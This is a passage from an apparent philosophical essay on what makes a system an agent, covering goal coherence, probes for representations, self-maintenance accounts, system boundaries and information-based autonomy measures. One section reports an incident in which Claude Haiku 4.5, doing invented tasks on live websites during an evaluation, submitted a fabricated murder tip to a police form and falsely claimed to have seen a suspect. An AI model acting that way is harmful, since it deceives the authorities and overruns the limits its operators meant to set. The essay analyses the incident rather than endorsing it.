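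We can check Shea's claim about instrumentalism with the goal-directedness score from *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. Suppose a guest passes the buffet many times, equally hungry each time and with the same friends watching. He gorges himself on every other visit and takes nothing on the rest. Any fixed weighting of food against reputation favours the same choice on every visit, so it predicts his behaviour no better than a coin toss, and he scores 0. This supports Shea's claim. But if the investigator may also credit him with the goal of gorging himself on every other visit, he gets the top score of 0.69. Behaviour-based accounts therefore require coherence only if they also limit which goals we may attribute. Dennett attributes only the desires that a thing *ought* to have, but a purely mathematical measure needs someone to supply the limit.

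Shea's claim about realism holds up better. Imagine that the language agent looking after the website has instructions to keep the site fast and to keep costs down. On Monday it reads that the site is slow and rents two more servers. On Tuesday it reads the bill and cancels them, and on Wednesday the site is slow again. Each time, the agent may have a real representation of a goal and a sensible plan for reaching it. Nothing in the requirement for representations rules this out. (It is a different failure from *goal drift*, in which a system gradually loses hold of a goal during a long task.)

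An agent does not necessarily need separate mechanisms for coherence. A system with only one goal has nothing to trade off, and a system whose goals happen never to conflict in its environment doesn't need such mechanisms either. A planner that rates every outcome with a single number already has its mechanism, because it trades off its goals when it calculates that number. Shea himself says that the more sophisticated ways of pursuing goals promote some coherence by themselves.

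People are often incoherent too, as Shea acknowledges, and we don't usually say that someone who alternates between dieting and bingeing has stopped being an agent. The research group AI Impacts considers the argument that an entity with inconsistent preferences is liable to lose things it values. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea might pay a little for each exchange and end up with the drink she started with. The group similarly concludes that advanced AI systems will be under some pressure to become coherent, but not that they must be.

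So the argument supports Shea's actual claim, that a system with several competing goals is more of an agent if something in it keeps them in balance. It does not show that every agent needs such a coherence mechanism. A realist has a particular reason to want a mechanism and not just coherent behaviour. A system's actions can fit together by luck, as James's wish to please his mother happened to fit his going to church, and then we cannot expect them to keep fitting together when its circumstances change.

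### Finding the representations

A critic may say that none of this helps if we can't tell whether a machine has representations, because the model-free player and the planner can make the same moves. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, adds that we may most want to know about a path that the system considered but did not take, which leaves no trace in its behaviour.

Sion describes a 2007 study in which Johnson and Redish observed something like this in rats. They recorded from the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in navigation, while the rats paused at a difficult choice. The activity briefly represented places ahead of the rat, first along one path and then along another.

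Sion looked for something comparable in a language model, using a *probe*, a small program trained to read information from a network's internal activity. The model chose between paths in simple worlds described in text, and the probe had to recover a path that the model had not chosen. It scored 2%, while a baseline that knew only the text and the model's choice scored 19.5%. A follow-up showed that a probe that can identify the chosen path may work out the other one by elimination, so even a high score would not have shown that the model represented it. Sion then matched pairs of worlds so that elimination could not help. The probe was right 52.1% of the time, not reliably better than the 50% expected by chance.

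Sion does not conclude that the model lacked such representations, since the search may have failed because it used the wrong instrument. A successful search would also have been inconclusive, because a network can contain information it never uses.

Realists can reply that investigators can change a state as well as read it, and see whether the behaviour changes as it should. Sion recounts that in 2023 Li and colleagues found a representation of the board inside a network trained on the game Othello, then changed that representation to test whether it affected what the network did. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes interventions to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from systems with mechanisms that store goals and keep them stable.

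Some philosophers require more. In Sprevak and Fallon's summary, John Krakauer and William Ramsey argue that a state may lie on the causal path from stimulus to response without representing anything, so the evidence should also cover how later computations use it. Zina Ward likewise holds that a state that directs behaviour, as goals do, is a representation and not just a trigger only if it can bring about its outcome without depending on any one specific behaviour. A thermostat's signal to switch on the heating looks like a trigger on this view.

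Miłkowski, in *Representationalism and Rationality*, offers a more general reason to believe in representations. He argues that an agent that learns from a mistake must have got something wrong, that this error must have helped cause the failure, and that the agent must therefore have representations that help cause its behaviour. But the model-free player also learns from its mistakes, when a move it rated highly turns out badly. If its scores are representations, the argument gives us reason to expect some representations in any learner, though it doesn't show whether they include beliefs and goals.

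The objection is therefore a warning about evidence and doesn't count against the idea that agency requires representations. It is also less serious for machines because, unlike an animal, a program can be restarted from the same point a thousand times, with one internal state changed on each run.

### Systems that keep themselves going

In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) wanted a definition that did not begin with minds. They assumed that an agent is at least a system that does something by itself according to some goal or norm, and drew three conditions from that assumption.

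*Individuality* requires a system to mark itself off from its surroundings. We can call a desk, a lamp and a computer a "workplace", but only our interest makes them one thing. Barandiaran and colleagues think that the same is usually true of robots, whose parts are bolted together but form a unit only because they do something an observer finds useful. A cell, by contrast, constantly rebuilds the membrane that separates it from everything else. They add that if every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer would need another observer, and so on without end. This shows that some agents must draw their own boundaries. It doesn't quite show that all of them must, since the series could end with a biologist who draws a boundary around a robot.

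*Interactional asymmetry* means that the system must be the active source of what passes between it and its environment. Barandiaran and colleagues first consider whether the agent is whichever side supplies the energy, but a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. They then consider statistical measures of influence. Those would struggle to distinguish a man diving off a cliff from a man falling off it, because gravity governs nearly all of both descents. Their solution is that an agent changes the terms of the interaction. They write the state of the system as S and that of the environment as E:

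dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q.

In the first two equations, the system and its environment affect each other under a set of conditions Q. The third equation makes the relation unequal because, for some period T, the system's own state changes some of those conditions, p. The diver does this when he uses his legs to jump, which takes him from interacting with solid ground to interacting with the air. He controls almost nothing on the way down, but he caused the change from one situation to the other.

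Barandiaran and colleagues also require *normativity*, meaning that the system must regulate its interaction with its environment by a norm of its own, which it can fail to meet. They add this because a movement can come from within a system without being its action, as with the tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease. Unlike a planet, which cannot fail to follow the law of gravity, a cell can fail to take in enough food, and it falls apart if it does. Some conditions are therefore good or bad for the cell itself, whatever anyone else thinks of them.

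Barandiaran and colleagues' examples show that a system needs to meet all three conditions. A kitten warmed by its mother is an individual and benefits from the warmth, but the mother is the one acting. A cell that takes in water by passive osmosis may benefit, but it isn't driving the process. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three conditions. They define agency as "an autonomous organization that adaptively regulates its coupling with its environment" and helps to sustain itself by doing so.

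Barandiaran and colleagues say explicitly that the system need not be a living organism. In *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, Longin (2020) argues that AI systems already meet the conditions, because their hardware or software sets them apart from their surroundings, they use computational resources to interact with those surroundings, and their programming gives them a goal. Longin takes this as a sign that the definition lets in too much. But his reading makes the definition much easier to meet, since Barandiaran and colleagues meant to exclude systems whose boundary comes from the manufacturer and whose goal comes from the programmer.

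A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its dock when the battery is low does something to keep itself running. However, it does not make or repair its battery, and if it fails to reach the dock, it stops running but is not damaged. A machine that had to keep rebuilding its own parts to continue existing would be a much better candidate for agency.

### Potter and Mitchell's eight criteria

In *Naturalising Agent Causation*, Potter and Mitchell (2022) propose eight criteria that together would give an organism as a whole a role in causing its own movements. They are responding to the worry that an organism's surroundings, some part inside it, or the physics of its particles may cause it to move, each of which would seem to leave the whole organism with no role. They treat each criterion as a matter of degree and say that living things are not necessarily the only systems that could qualify.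 They do not assess individual machines, but the criteria are definite enough to apply to them.

| Criterion | What it requires | Could a machine meet it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thermodynamic autonomy | A physical boundary, and an inside that stays out of equilibrium with the surroundings | In part, though others supply the casing and the power |
| Persistence | Lasting through time, which living things do by constantly renewing themselves | It lasts, but more as a rock does than as a cell does |
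| Endogenous activity | Internal activity that inputs influence but do not dictate | Yes, if its software runs continuously; a language model waiting for a prompt has none |
| Holistic integration | Parts so interdependent that no one of them accounts for the behaviour | Perhaps, within a neural network; less so in a language agent with a separate notes file and tools |
| Low-level indeterminacy | A microscopic state that does not fix what happens next | Yes; Potter and Mitchell think quantum physics makes this true of every physical system |
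| Multiple realisability | Effects that depend on a larger pattern and not on its microscopic details | Yes; many arrangements of electrons store the same digit |
| Historicity | A past that explains why the system responds as it does | Yes, if it has learned, though its builders usually chose what to reward |
| Agent-level normativity | Outcomes that are good or bad for the system as a whole | This is the hardest; it isn't clear that losing is bad for a chess program |

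Neurons illustrate multiple realisability, the least familiar of these criteria. A typical neuron fires if enough signals reach it within a short time, often regardless of their exact timing. Potter and Mitchell conclude that the larger pattern of signals causes the firing, because the result depends on that pattern rather than on such details.

Potter and Mitchell also disagree with Davidson. Critics of his account complain that it reduces the agent to a place where mental states act on one another. Potter and Mitchell reply that only an agent can have a belief, so a belief that causes an action is already an agent causing it. Davidson could probably accept that. The disagreement that matters for machines is about what gives an internal state its meaning. For Potter and Mitchell, food means something good to a bacterium because moving towards it helped the bacterium's ancestors to survive.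 Training also shapes a program's states, but usually by rewarding something other than the program's survival.

### Burge's primitive agency

In work published in 2009 and 2010, Tyler Burge described a form of agency, which he calls *primitive agency*, that depends on neither of these requirements. Behaviour is an action in this sense if it issues from the central behavioural capacities of the whole organism. A single-celled organism acts when it swims, even if it represents nothing, whereas its digestion is a process going on inside it. Digestion does far more than any one swimming stroke to keep the organism alive, so contributing to metabolism cannot be what makes something an action.

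Burge's account fits the way we ordinarily talk about animals, but it depends heavily on what "central" means. In *Agency in the Natural World*, Pollon (2019) considers whether the word could refer to the nucleus of a cell or to a central nervous system, and concludes that no observation could refute the account. The difficulty is at least as great for a machine, because we would have to say which of its capacities are central before we could tell its actions from its other processes.

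Pollon agrees with Burge that a basic account of agency should not mention representations. We don't know how far down the tree of life agency extends, or which organisms have representations. His own proposal is *utopic behaviour*, in which an organism moves towards the best overall place for it, given several features of its environment that often favour different places. He uses simple organisms such as the single-celled alga *Chlamydomonas* and the water flea *Daphnia* as evidence. If he is right, some very simple creatures make the kind of trade-off that Shea made at the buffet.

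### Does self-maintenance describe life or agency?

Burge's example of digestion suggests the main objection to the self-maintenance accounts, which is that they may explain what it is to be alive but not what it is to act. Barandiaran and colleagues can answer the simplest version of this objection, because they never claimed that everything a living thing undergoes is an action. In their example, a cell undergoing passive osmosis is alive but is not acting.

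Fulda argues in *Naturalizing Biological Agency* that we need an agent's goals to explain its behaviour. When a cheetah chases a gazelle, it turns left because the gazelle jumped left, and it would have turned right if the gazelle had gone right. An amoeba hunting its prey behaves similarly, although its machinery is completely different. The goal of catching the prey explains the turns in both cases. A description of how each body maintains itself shows where the agent fits into the physical world, but it doesn't explain why the cheetah went left.

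Fulda proposes a two-stage approach. We first identify agents by their behaviour, looking for systems that keep to a goal despite disturbances and change course when they have to. We then use the theory of self-maintenance to explain how such systems are physically possible. For Fulda, self-maintenance therefore explains agency in organisms but isn't the test for recognising it. A guided missile would pass a purely behavioural test, but Fulda excludes it because its goal comes from its designers, whereas an organism's goals are its own.

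Self-maintenance accounts have difficulty explaining what makes a person's goals her own. Someone on hunger strike is clearly acting, even though her action harms her metabolism. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for this by saying that norms can also belong to self-sustaining psychological or cultural patterns. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) likewise traces a path from self-maintaining protocells to human autonomy. But if a way of life can supply norms that override the body's needs, it is not obvious why a machine would need a metabolism to have norms of its own. It might be enough for the machine to have self-sustaining habits or commitments that it can succeed or fail in living up to. A defender can reply that such patterns grew out of a living body in every known case, but this doesn't show that they could arise only that way.

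### Choosing a standard

The right standard depends on the purpose of the judgement. A pedestrian who wants to know whether a delivery robot will go around her needs only a useful description of it. An engineer predicting what the robot will do when half the streets are closed should find out whether it models the outcomes of its actions. If she also plans to leave it unsupervised for a month with several goals, she should look for a mechanism that balances them.

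For questions of moral status, the levels of robust agency are more helpful. Long and colleagues point out that, on some views, satisfying a being's desires makes its life go better even if it doesn't feel the satisfaction. On those views, an intentional agent may already have interests that count. Some moral theories base rights on the ability to make agreements with others, which requires rational agency. The self-maintenance criteria are a better fit for someone who believes that nothing can matter to a system unless it has an existence of its own to lose.

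We could hold a machine responsible only if it reached at least the rational level and we knew how far its actions began with the machine rather than its operator. A biologist who wants to know where action begins in nature needs neither condition. Burge's criteria or those of Barandiaran and colleagues suit her better, because a standard that required beliefs would rule out bacteria before she had examined them.

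## Deciding where the system begins and ends

An investigator who has chosen a standard still has to decide what to apply it to. A bacterium's membrane roughly marks where the bacterium begins and ends. A language agent has no such obvious boundary, since it may consist of a neural network on one company's computers, a scaffold on another's, some files, and arguably the person who gave it the task.

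We can't say whether an action was caused from within a system until we decide what the system includes. Suppose that on Monday the agent looking after the website writes in its notes file that the server runs out of memory whenever a backup starts. On Friday a backup starts, and the agent restarts the server before anything goes wrong. We can describe these same events in two ways. If the notes file is part of the agent, then one of the agent's own stored states made the difference, but if the file lies outside, the agent merely responded to text it received on Friday.

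### Four boundaries around one agent

| What we count as the system | What is internal | What is input | Where Monday's note falls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The network's weights (the numbers that training fixed) | Whatever the network learned in training | All the text it reads, including words it has just produced | Outside |
| The weights and the context window | Also the text so far, including any plan the model has written in this run | Whatever the scaffold adds: the task, notes, logs and replies from tools | Outside until the scaffold loads it |
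| The model, its scaffold and its files | Also the notes, the rules for retrying and stopping, and the software that picks each piece of text | The user's task, the error log and the server's replies | Inside |
| All of this and the user | Also the user's wish to keep the site running | The server, its visitors and the hosting company's bill | Inside |

If we count only the weights as the system, it doesn't choose any words, because software outside the network picks each one. The weights were the same on Monday and Friday, so they can't explain why the restart happened on Friday. They do help explain why this model restarted the server in response to the note, when another model might not have.

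If the system includes the context window, it includes whatever the model has written since the run began. A plan in the model's first paragraph can then be an internal cause of its last command, provided that such text counts as memory and not as stimulus. Nothing specific to this agent lasts from Monday to Friday unless the system also includes the files. Most people mean this larger system when they talk about a language agent.

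Counting the user as part of the system turns her instructions into internal states, which makes the system look much more autonomous although the software has not changed. The extreme case is a boundary drawn around the whole universe, which receives no input, so everything that happens in it comes from within. An investigator who is free to move the boundary after seeing the results can therefore make almost any system pass a test of causal autonomy.

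### The Cartesian cut

Engineers drew the line between the network and its scaffold. Sainburg and Weinreb (2026), in *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI*, describe a language agent as a predictive core joined to an engineered runtime. The core is a language model that learned mainly by predicting text people had written, and the runtime is roughly what we have been calling the scaffold. They call the division between the two the Cartesian cut, after Descartes' division between mind and body, but they mean it as a description of software, not a claim about minds. The cut lies inside the agent, unlike the line in Arbital's older idea of a *Cartesian agent*, which separates an agent from its environment.

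Only text in an agreed format crosses the boundary between the model and the software around it. The software sends prompts, which include a description of the available tools, and the model returns its reasoning and its requests to use those tools.

Much of the information in the runtime and the core never passes between them. The runtime may have a rule that the agent must stop and email the owner after three failed restarts, but the core has no access to that rule unless the runtime writes it into the prompt. Likewise, the core may contain some trace of how uncertain its prediction is, but this can't affect the runtime until the core outputs it as words or as part of a command. Sainburg and Weinreb contrast this with the brain, where the circuits that predict, remember and control the muscles are densely connected, with no single narrow channel between them.

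Suppose an agent stops after three failed attempts and sends an email because a programmer wrote a rule telling it to. To an observer, it appears to have given up. If we draw the boundary around the whole agent, the cause was internal, but the learned model played no part in applying the rule. Sainburg and Weinreb would call this *exogenous control*, in which a function such as setting goals, granting permissions or deciding when to stop lies outside the learned model. Control is *endogenous* when the learned system performs the function itself. The distinction is useful because an action can originate inside the agent without depending on anything it learned.

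Where the boundary is drawn also affects what a test measures. Sainburg and Weinreb note that small changes to a prompt's format, or to the way the runtime records memories, can change an agent's behaviour considerably even when the task stays the same. A test intended to measure the model may therefore largely measure the wrapper, the software around it. The boundary can also shift over time. As developers reward models for success over long sequences of tool use, the models learn when to retry, what to save and when to stop. Sainburg and Weinreb expect more control to move from the wrapper into the model in this way.

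In *Critique of the Agent Model*, Eric Xing and his collaborators use a similar line to separate agents from non-agents. They say a genuine agent's goals, identity, decision-making, self-regulation and learning must be inside the system, not assembled from external scaffolding. The website agent would not qualify, because its memory is a file.

Whether the agent's note is stored in a file or in its weights probably shouldn't matter much by itself. If engineers trained the content of Monday's note into the weights, the agent might do the same thing on Friday. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that even a person's notebook can be part of her mind if she relies on it as other people rely on memory. A better reason to doubt that the file is part of the agent is that other people can easily rewrite it, as the delivery robot's operator rewrote its destination every night. But that objection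 is about who writes the stored state, and it applies to weights too, since a company that can retrain a network can rewrite them.

### Arbitrary, or only relative?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that no system is an agent or a non-agent in itself. They split the conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues into four: having a boundary, being the source of one's actions, having a goal, and adapting to pursue it. They argue that checking any of these requires first making a choice.

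Abel and colleagues illustrate the choice of boundary with Niels Bohr's example of a person using a stick, which we may count as part of her or as part of her surroundings. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables the investigator includes in her causal model, as *Discovering Agents* already acknowledged. We also need a principle for attributing goals, as we did with the lectern, or a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° would count as wanting exactly that. Whether a system adapts depends on which changes of behaviour count, much as it depended on the level of abstraction for Floridi and Sanders. Abel and colleagues call a full set of these choices a *reference frame*. Since agency requires all four conditions, they conclude that agency is also relative to a frame.

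They also make the stronger claim that the choice of frame is "arbitrary". Velocity is relative too. A passenger sitting on a train is motionless relative to her seat and moves at 100 km/h relative to the track, but that doesn't mean her speed is whatever we like. Once we choose a frame, her speed has one correct value, and a simple rule converts it into the value for any other frame. Some facts, such as whether two trains collide, are the same in every frame.

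Some facts about agency also stay the same wherever we draw the line. If someone had deleted the note on Thursday, the agent would not have restarted the server on Friday. Moving the line only changes whether we call the note a stored state or an input. But nobody has a conversion rule for agency, a formula that turns a verdict about the weights into a verdict about the whole agent. Abel and colleagues leave a precise definition of a reference frame to later work.

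The comparison with velocity is also slightly misleading about the boundary. A traveller may weigh 70 kg alone and 90 kg with her suitcase, but that doesn't make weight relative to a frame, because we have weighed two different things. Similarly, the network and the network with its files are two systems, and one may be an agent when the other isn't. Abel and colleagues foresee this reply and say their case doesn't depend on the boundary alone. That is fair, but the other choices it depends on are largely choices of a standard, and people can have good reasons for preferring one to another.

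People can have good reasons for choosing a particular boundary. A company deciding whether to replace the model wants to know what the weights contribute. Someone deciding whether to leave the agent unsupervised for a month should include the scaffold and the files, because they will all be in use while she is away. A court that has to divide responsibility between the user and the agent must leave the user outside the boundary. So whether a system is an agent depends on where we draw its boundary, but the purpose of the question usually rules out most of the options. Some researchers hope to avoid choosing by calculating a system's causal borders from how strongly its parts affect one another.

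### The puppeteer's beliefs

Wherever we draw a system's boundary, something outside will influence what happens inside, so we need to know which influences count against its being an agent. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini propose an answer in *AI Wellbeing*. A marionette can behave in ways as complex as its puppeteer likes, and an observer could describe it as having beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think it has none, because the explanation for each of its movements depends on the puppeteer's thoughts about that movement.

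Sorbonne Université's *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of teaching slides, calls the general principle the *Reality Requirement*. A thing has mental states only if no other being's beliefs and desires about its behaviour explain everything it does. This excludes the characters in a novel, whose author works out what each would do. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think it also excludes Microsoft. If Microsoft sues Google, some lawyer has to file the papers, and she does so because of what she believes about Microsoft's action.

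A system can satisfy the principle despite a great deal of outside influence. If the user tells the website agent to restart the server now, her thoughts about the restart explain it. But if the agent restarts the server when she has only asked it to keep the site running, her thoughts don't explain the restart, because she may never have considered one. According to the slides, language agents satisfy the principle for this reason.

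The characters in Smallville may not pass so easily. The software asks a language model what a character with certain memories and goals would do next, much as the novelist asks herself about hers. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could say that the model is part of the character, but the lawyer is part of Microsoft, and her beliefs still count against its being an agent. Their better reply is that the model, unlike the novelist and the lawyer, may have no beliefs or desires of its own. They doubt that language models on their own have desires stable enough to make them agents. Whether the character is an agent then depends on whether the model has beliefs and desires.

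### An output nobody ordered

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. That October, the company disclosed four kinds of unintended action, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

Anthropic had set its Claude model to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions barred the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. One page described a killing and had a form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching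 the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. The tip went to spam. Neither Anthropic nor the police knew it existed until Anthropic found it in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026).

For ten weeks no person had any belief about this tip, so nobody's beliefs about it can explain why the model sent it. Anthropic's staff did have beliefs about the general kind of thing the model would do, and those beliefs explain why it was performing tasks on web pages at all, but a puppeteer contributes much more than that. Under the Reality Requirement, the tip does not count against the model.

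Meeting the requirement only removes one reason for denying that a system has mental states. It doesn't show that the system is an agent, because nobody's beliefs explain how a die lands either, and a die is not an agent.

Tracing the source of each part of the tip is more informative. The street came from the page, and the order to perform tasks came from Anthropic. The claim to have seen someone came from neither, so it must depend heavily on what the network learned in training. The model also had to invent the task of sending a tip. If we count only the weights as the system, that task became another input as soon as the model put it into words. If we include the context window, the system was pursuing a goal it had set itself moments earlier, though it had been ordered to set one.

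Anthropic's two remedies fall on opposite sides of the Cartesian cut between agent and environment. It is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely, as Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports, and it has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations. Without that access, the same weights could not have reached the police. Whatever we decide about the model, the company chose to run the test on live websites with instructions that did not rule out submitting forms.

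### Agency as a relation

Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents without Agency*, would reject the search for the right boundary. They argue that agency is a status people give to one another, and sometimes to machines, when holding someone to account, rather than a property that any single system has to any degree. This status can change with the observer and the setting. They cite a study in which some people who talked to a chatbot came to regard it as an agent and others didn't. They also note that some languages, including Samoan, can mark "the boy" differently in "the boy threw the rock" and "the boy fell", which gives anthropologists a clue about whom the speakers treat as an agent.

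Their argument is also political, because if the public comes to see AI models as agents, companies can shift blame onto their products. The police tip shows how easily this could happen. Novaknown's headline presented Claude as the filer, whereas the Philadelphia police, in a statement that Fortune quotes, said it was up to technology companies to prevent such submissions.

Calling something an agent affects who gets blamed, as Timaite and Castelle point out. But we can blame a company for what its system does even if the system is an agent, just as we can hold an employer liable for an employee. Attributions can also be mistaken, as they were when people saw intentions in Heider and Simmel's moving shapes. Whether the model would have sent the tip under different instructions doesn't depend on how anyone regards it. The relational view explains much about how people use the word "agent",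 but an engineer who wants to prevent the next false tip still has to find which part of the system to change.

### Stating the boundary

Before running a test, an investigator should write down which parts she counts as the system, what crosses the boundary in each direction, and what period the test covers. She should also say who can rewrite the system's stored states, since a file that the operator edits every night is internal in a much weaker sense than one that only the system edits. If moving the boundary slightly would reverse the result, she should report both results.

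For the website agent, the entry might read: "The system is the model, its scaffold and its notes file, from Monday to Friday. Its inputs are the user's task, the error log and the server's replies, and its outputs are commands to the server. Only the agent edited the notes. Friday's restart depended on a note from Monday, which would count as an input if the notes file were outside the boundary."

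## Testing whether actions are caused from within

Once an investigator has fixed a system's boundary, she can ask how much of its behaviour comes from inside. For the website agent, she could delete Monday's note and see whether the agent still restarts the server on Friday. That test covers only one note and one action. Several researchers have wanted a general numerical measure of how far any system's own states, as opposed to its inputs, determine what it does.

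### Two measures of autonomy

Most of these measures count information in bits. A fair coin has one bit of uncertainty, or *entropy*, and anything that tells us the result in advance removes that bit. *Conditional mutual information* is the amount by which learning one thing reduces our uncertainty about a second when we already know a third. If A is a system's action, M a state stored inside it and E the stimulus from its environment, then

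I(A; M | E) = H(A | E) − H(A | E, M).

H(A | E) is the uncertainty about the action that remains when we know the stimulus, and H(A | E, M) is the uncertainty that remains when we also know the stored state. If the two are equal, knowing the stored state doesn't help us predict the action once we know the stimulus.

Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy*, built a tentative measure of autonomy from this quantity. They ask how well a system's present state S predicts its next one, given the history of the environment:

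A_m = I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ | Eₙ, …, Eₙ₋ₘ).

The number m sets how far back the history goes. The test conditions on the environment since two successive states of a system may resemble each other only because both follow the same surroundings. For example, a weather vane points the same way at noon and at one o'clock if the wind hasn't changed, but its position at noon didn't cause its position at one.

Conditioning on the environment's history works well if the system can't influence its environment. If the system controls its environment completely, that history is largely a record of what the system did, and conditioning on it would subtract the system's own influence. In that case, Bertschinger and colleagues leave the environment out and use I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ). When the system and environment influence each other, observation alone can't show which one produced a correlation, so they define a causal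 version of the measure, which requires knowledge of how the parts interact.

Seth (2010), in *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality*, took a similar idea from econometrics, where one variable "Granger-causes" another if its past helps to predict the other's future. A variable is *G-autonomous* if its own past helps to predict its future better than the past of external variables does alone. Barrett, Barnett and Seth (2010), in *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance*, give the calculation. One regression predicts the variable from the past of the external variables, and a second also uses the variable's own past. Then

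G-autonomy = ln(error variance of the first ÷ error variance of the second).

If the variable's own past does not reduce the error variance, the score is 0. If it halves the error variance, the score is ln 2, or about 0.69.

The two measures are closely related. Barrett and colleagues show that when all the variables are normally distributed, Granger causality is exactly twice the corresponding conditional mutual information, and the same algebra applies to G-autonomy. The main practical difference is that Seth's regressions detect only linear relationships.

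Both measures depend on where the investigator draws the system's boundary. Barrett and colleagues imagine an autonomous element with an exact duplicate. If the investigator counts the duplicate as part of the background, the element's own past no longer improves the prediction, and its measured autonomy disappears. If she counts the pair as one system, the autonomy returns. By the same reasoning, an investigator who left a backup of the website agent's notes outside the boundary could make the agent look much less autonomous than it is.

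### A worked example

Suppose a light comes on at the left or right (E), and a device presses a left or right button (A). The device also stores one bit (M). E and M are independent, and each is equally likely to take either of its two values. The action A replaces the next state in Bertschinger and colleagues' formula.

| Rule | What the device does | H(A given E) | H(A given E and M) | Internal contribution |
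| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A = E | Presses on the side of the light | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |
| A = E XOR M | Presses on the side of the light if M is 0, and on the other side if M is 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 bit |
| A = M | Presses the side stored in M, wherever the light is | 1 | 0 | 1 bit |
| A = noise | Tosses a fresh coin | 1 | 1 | 0 bits |

The first device scores 0 because it is a pure reflex, and the light alone determines whether it presses. The device that tosses a coin acts independently of the light, but its random behavior isn't autonomous. It also scores 0, because nothing stored in it determines what it does.

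However, the measure excludes only randomness that enters at the moment of acting. If the device tossed its coin a second earlier and stored the result, its rule would become A = M, and it would score a full bit.

The device that follows M scores as high as the XOR device, although it never responds to the light. We could make a machine score well on this measure by disconnecting its sensors, so maximal independence is not agency either.

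*Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment* (Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues, 2022) separates these two cases by splitting the measure into *unique* information, which the stored state provides by itself, and *synergistic* information, which it provides only in combination with the stimulus. When A = M, the whole bit is unique. With XOR, the whole bit is synergistic, because neither the light nor M alone helps us predict the press, but together they determine it.

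Bertschinger and colleagues acknowledge that synergy is a problem even for their causal measure, since neither the system nor the environment alone caused the result. We could just as well attribute the bit to the light, because I(A; E | M) is also 1. Seth's measure would score the XOR device 0, since neither bit alone correlates with the press and a linear prediction can't capture their combined effect. Yet of the four devices, this one looks most like an agent, because it uses a stored rule to determine how it responds to what it senses.

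None of these scores measures whether an action achieves anything. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil, 2026) compares two controllers that have to match a random binary challenge. Each passes the signal through a sensor, an internal channel and an actuator, with error rates of 10%, 5% and 10%. The controllers are identical except that the second reverses its action. The first succeeds 78.8% of the time and the second 21.2%, but both carry the same amount of information at each link (0.53, 0.71 and 0.53 bits).

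LuValle and colleagues also prove that success at such a task requires some information at every link, provided that the challenge is unpredictable and can affect the response only through those links. A success rate of 78.8% requires at least 0.25 bits at each link. The second controller may be just as purposeful but have the opposite goal, like the mouse that always ran away from the cheese. To judge it, we would then need to know its goal, which we can't learn from the amount of information.

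### Freedom from the present and freedom from the past

So far M has been a coin that nothing else influenced. Now let M be a copy of the previous stimulus, so that the device presses wherever the light was last time:

I(A; M | present stimulus) = 1 bit

I(A; M | present and previous stimulus) = 0 bits.

Someone who sees only the present light gains a full bit of information by looking inside the device, but someone who also saw the previous light gains nothing. The device is a delayed reflex, independent of the present stimulus but not of past ones.

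The website agent's note also came from an earlier input, Monday's error log. If we condition on that log, some of the note's contribution will disappear, but probably not all of it, because the same log could have led to a different note.

How much history we should condition on depends on the question. To find out whether a machine is merely reacting to what is in front of it, we condition on the present stimulus. To find out whether an operator settled the machine's choice the night before, we condition on what the operator wrote. More history is not always better. People also learn most of what they know from their surroundings, and in a deterministic system with a fixed starting state, a complete history of inputs determines every later state, so nothing is left to count as the system's own.

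Observation can also miss an internal cause. Suppose a second sensor keeps M matched to the light, and the device acts on M. The light then predicts every press, so the internal contribution comes out as 0 even though M causes every press. An investigator would discover this only by setting M to a value that doesn't match the light.

### Simulated agents that have to remember

In *When is an action caused from within?*, Juel and colleagues studied simulated creatures, called *animats*, whose brains were small enough that the researchers could work out the effect of every possible state. An animat's brain has up to eight nodes (two sensors, four hidden nodes and two motors), each of which is on or off. The animat moves left or right along the bottom of a grid while blocks drift down one at a time, and it has to catch blocks of some sizes and avoid others. A sensor registers only whether a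 block is somewhere above it, so the animat has to combine readings from several moments to tell which way a block is moving.

Juel and colleagues set three tasks. For each task, they evolved 50 separate populations of 100 animats over 30,000 generations. The animats mutated randomly, and the more successful ones had more offspring.

| Condition | Sensors | Catch blocks of size | Avoid blocks of size | Populations reaching 80% success |
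| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 2 | 1 | 3 | 49 of 50 |
| Hard task | 2 | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 48 of 50 |
| One sensor | 1 | 1 | 3 | 11 of 50 |

For each movement, they looked for the group of sensors and hidden nodes whose state a moment earlier had caused it. In simplified form, the *causal strength* of a candidate cause x for a motor state y is

α = the minimum over cuts of log₂[ p(x | y) ÷ p_cut(x | y) ].

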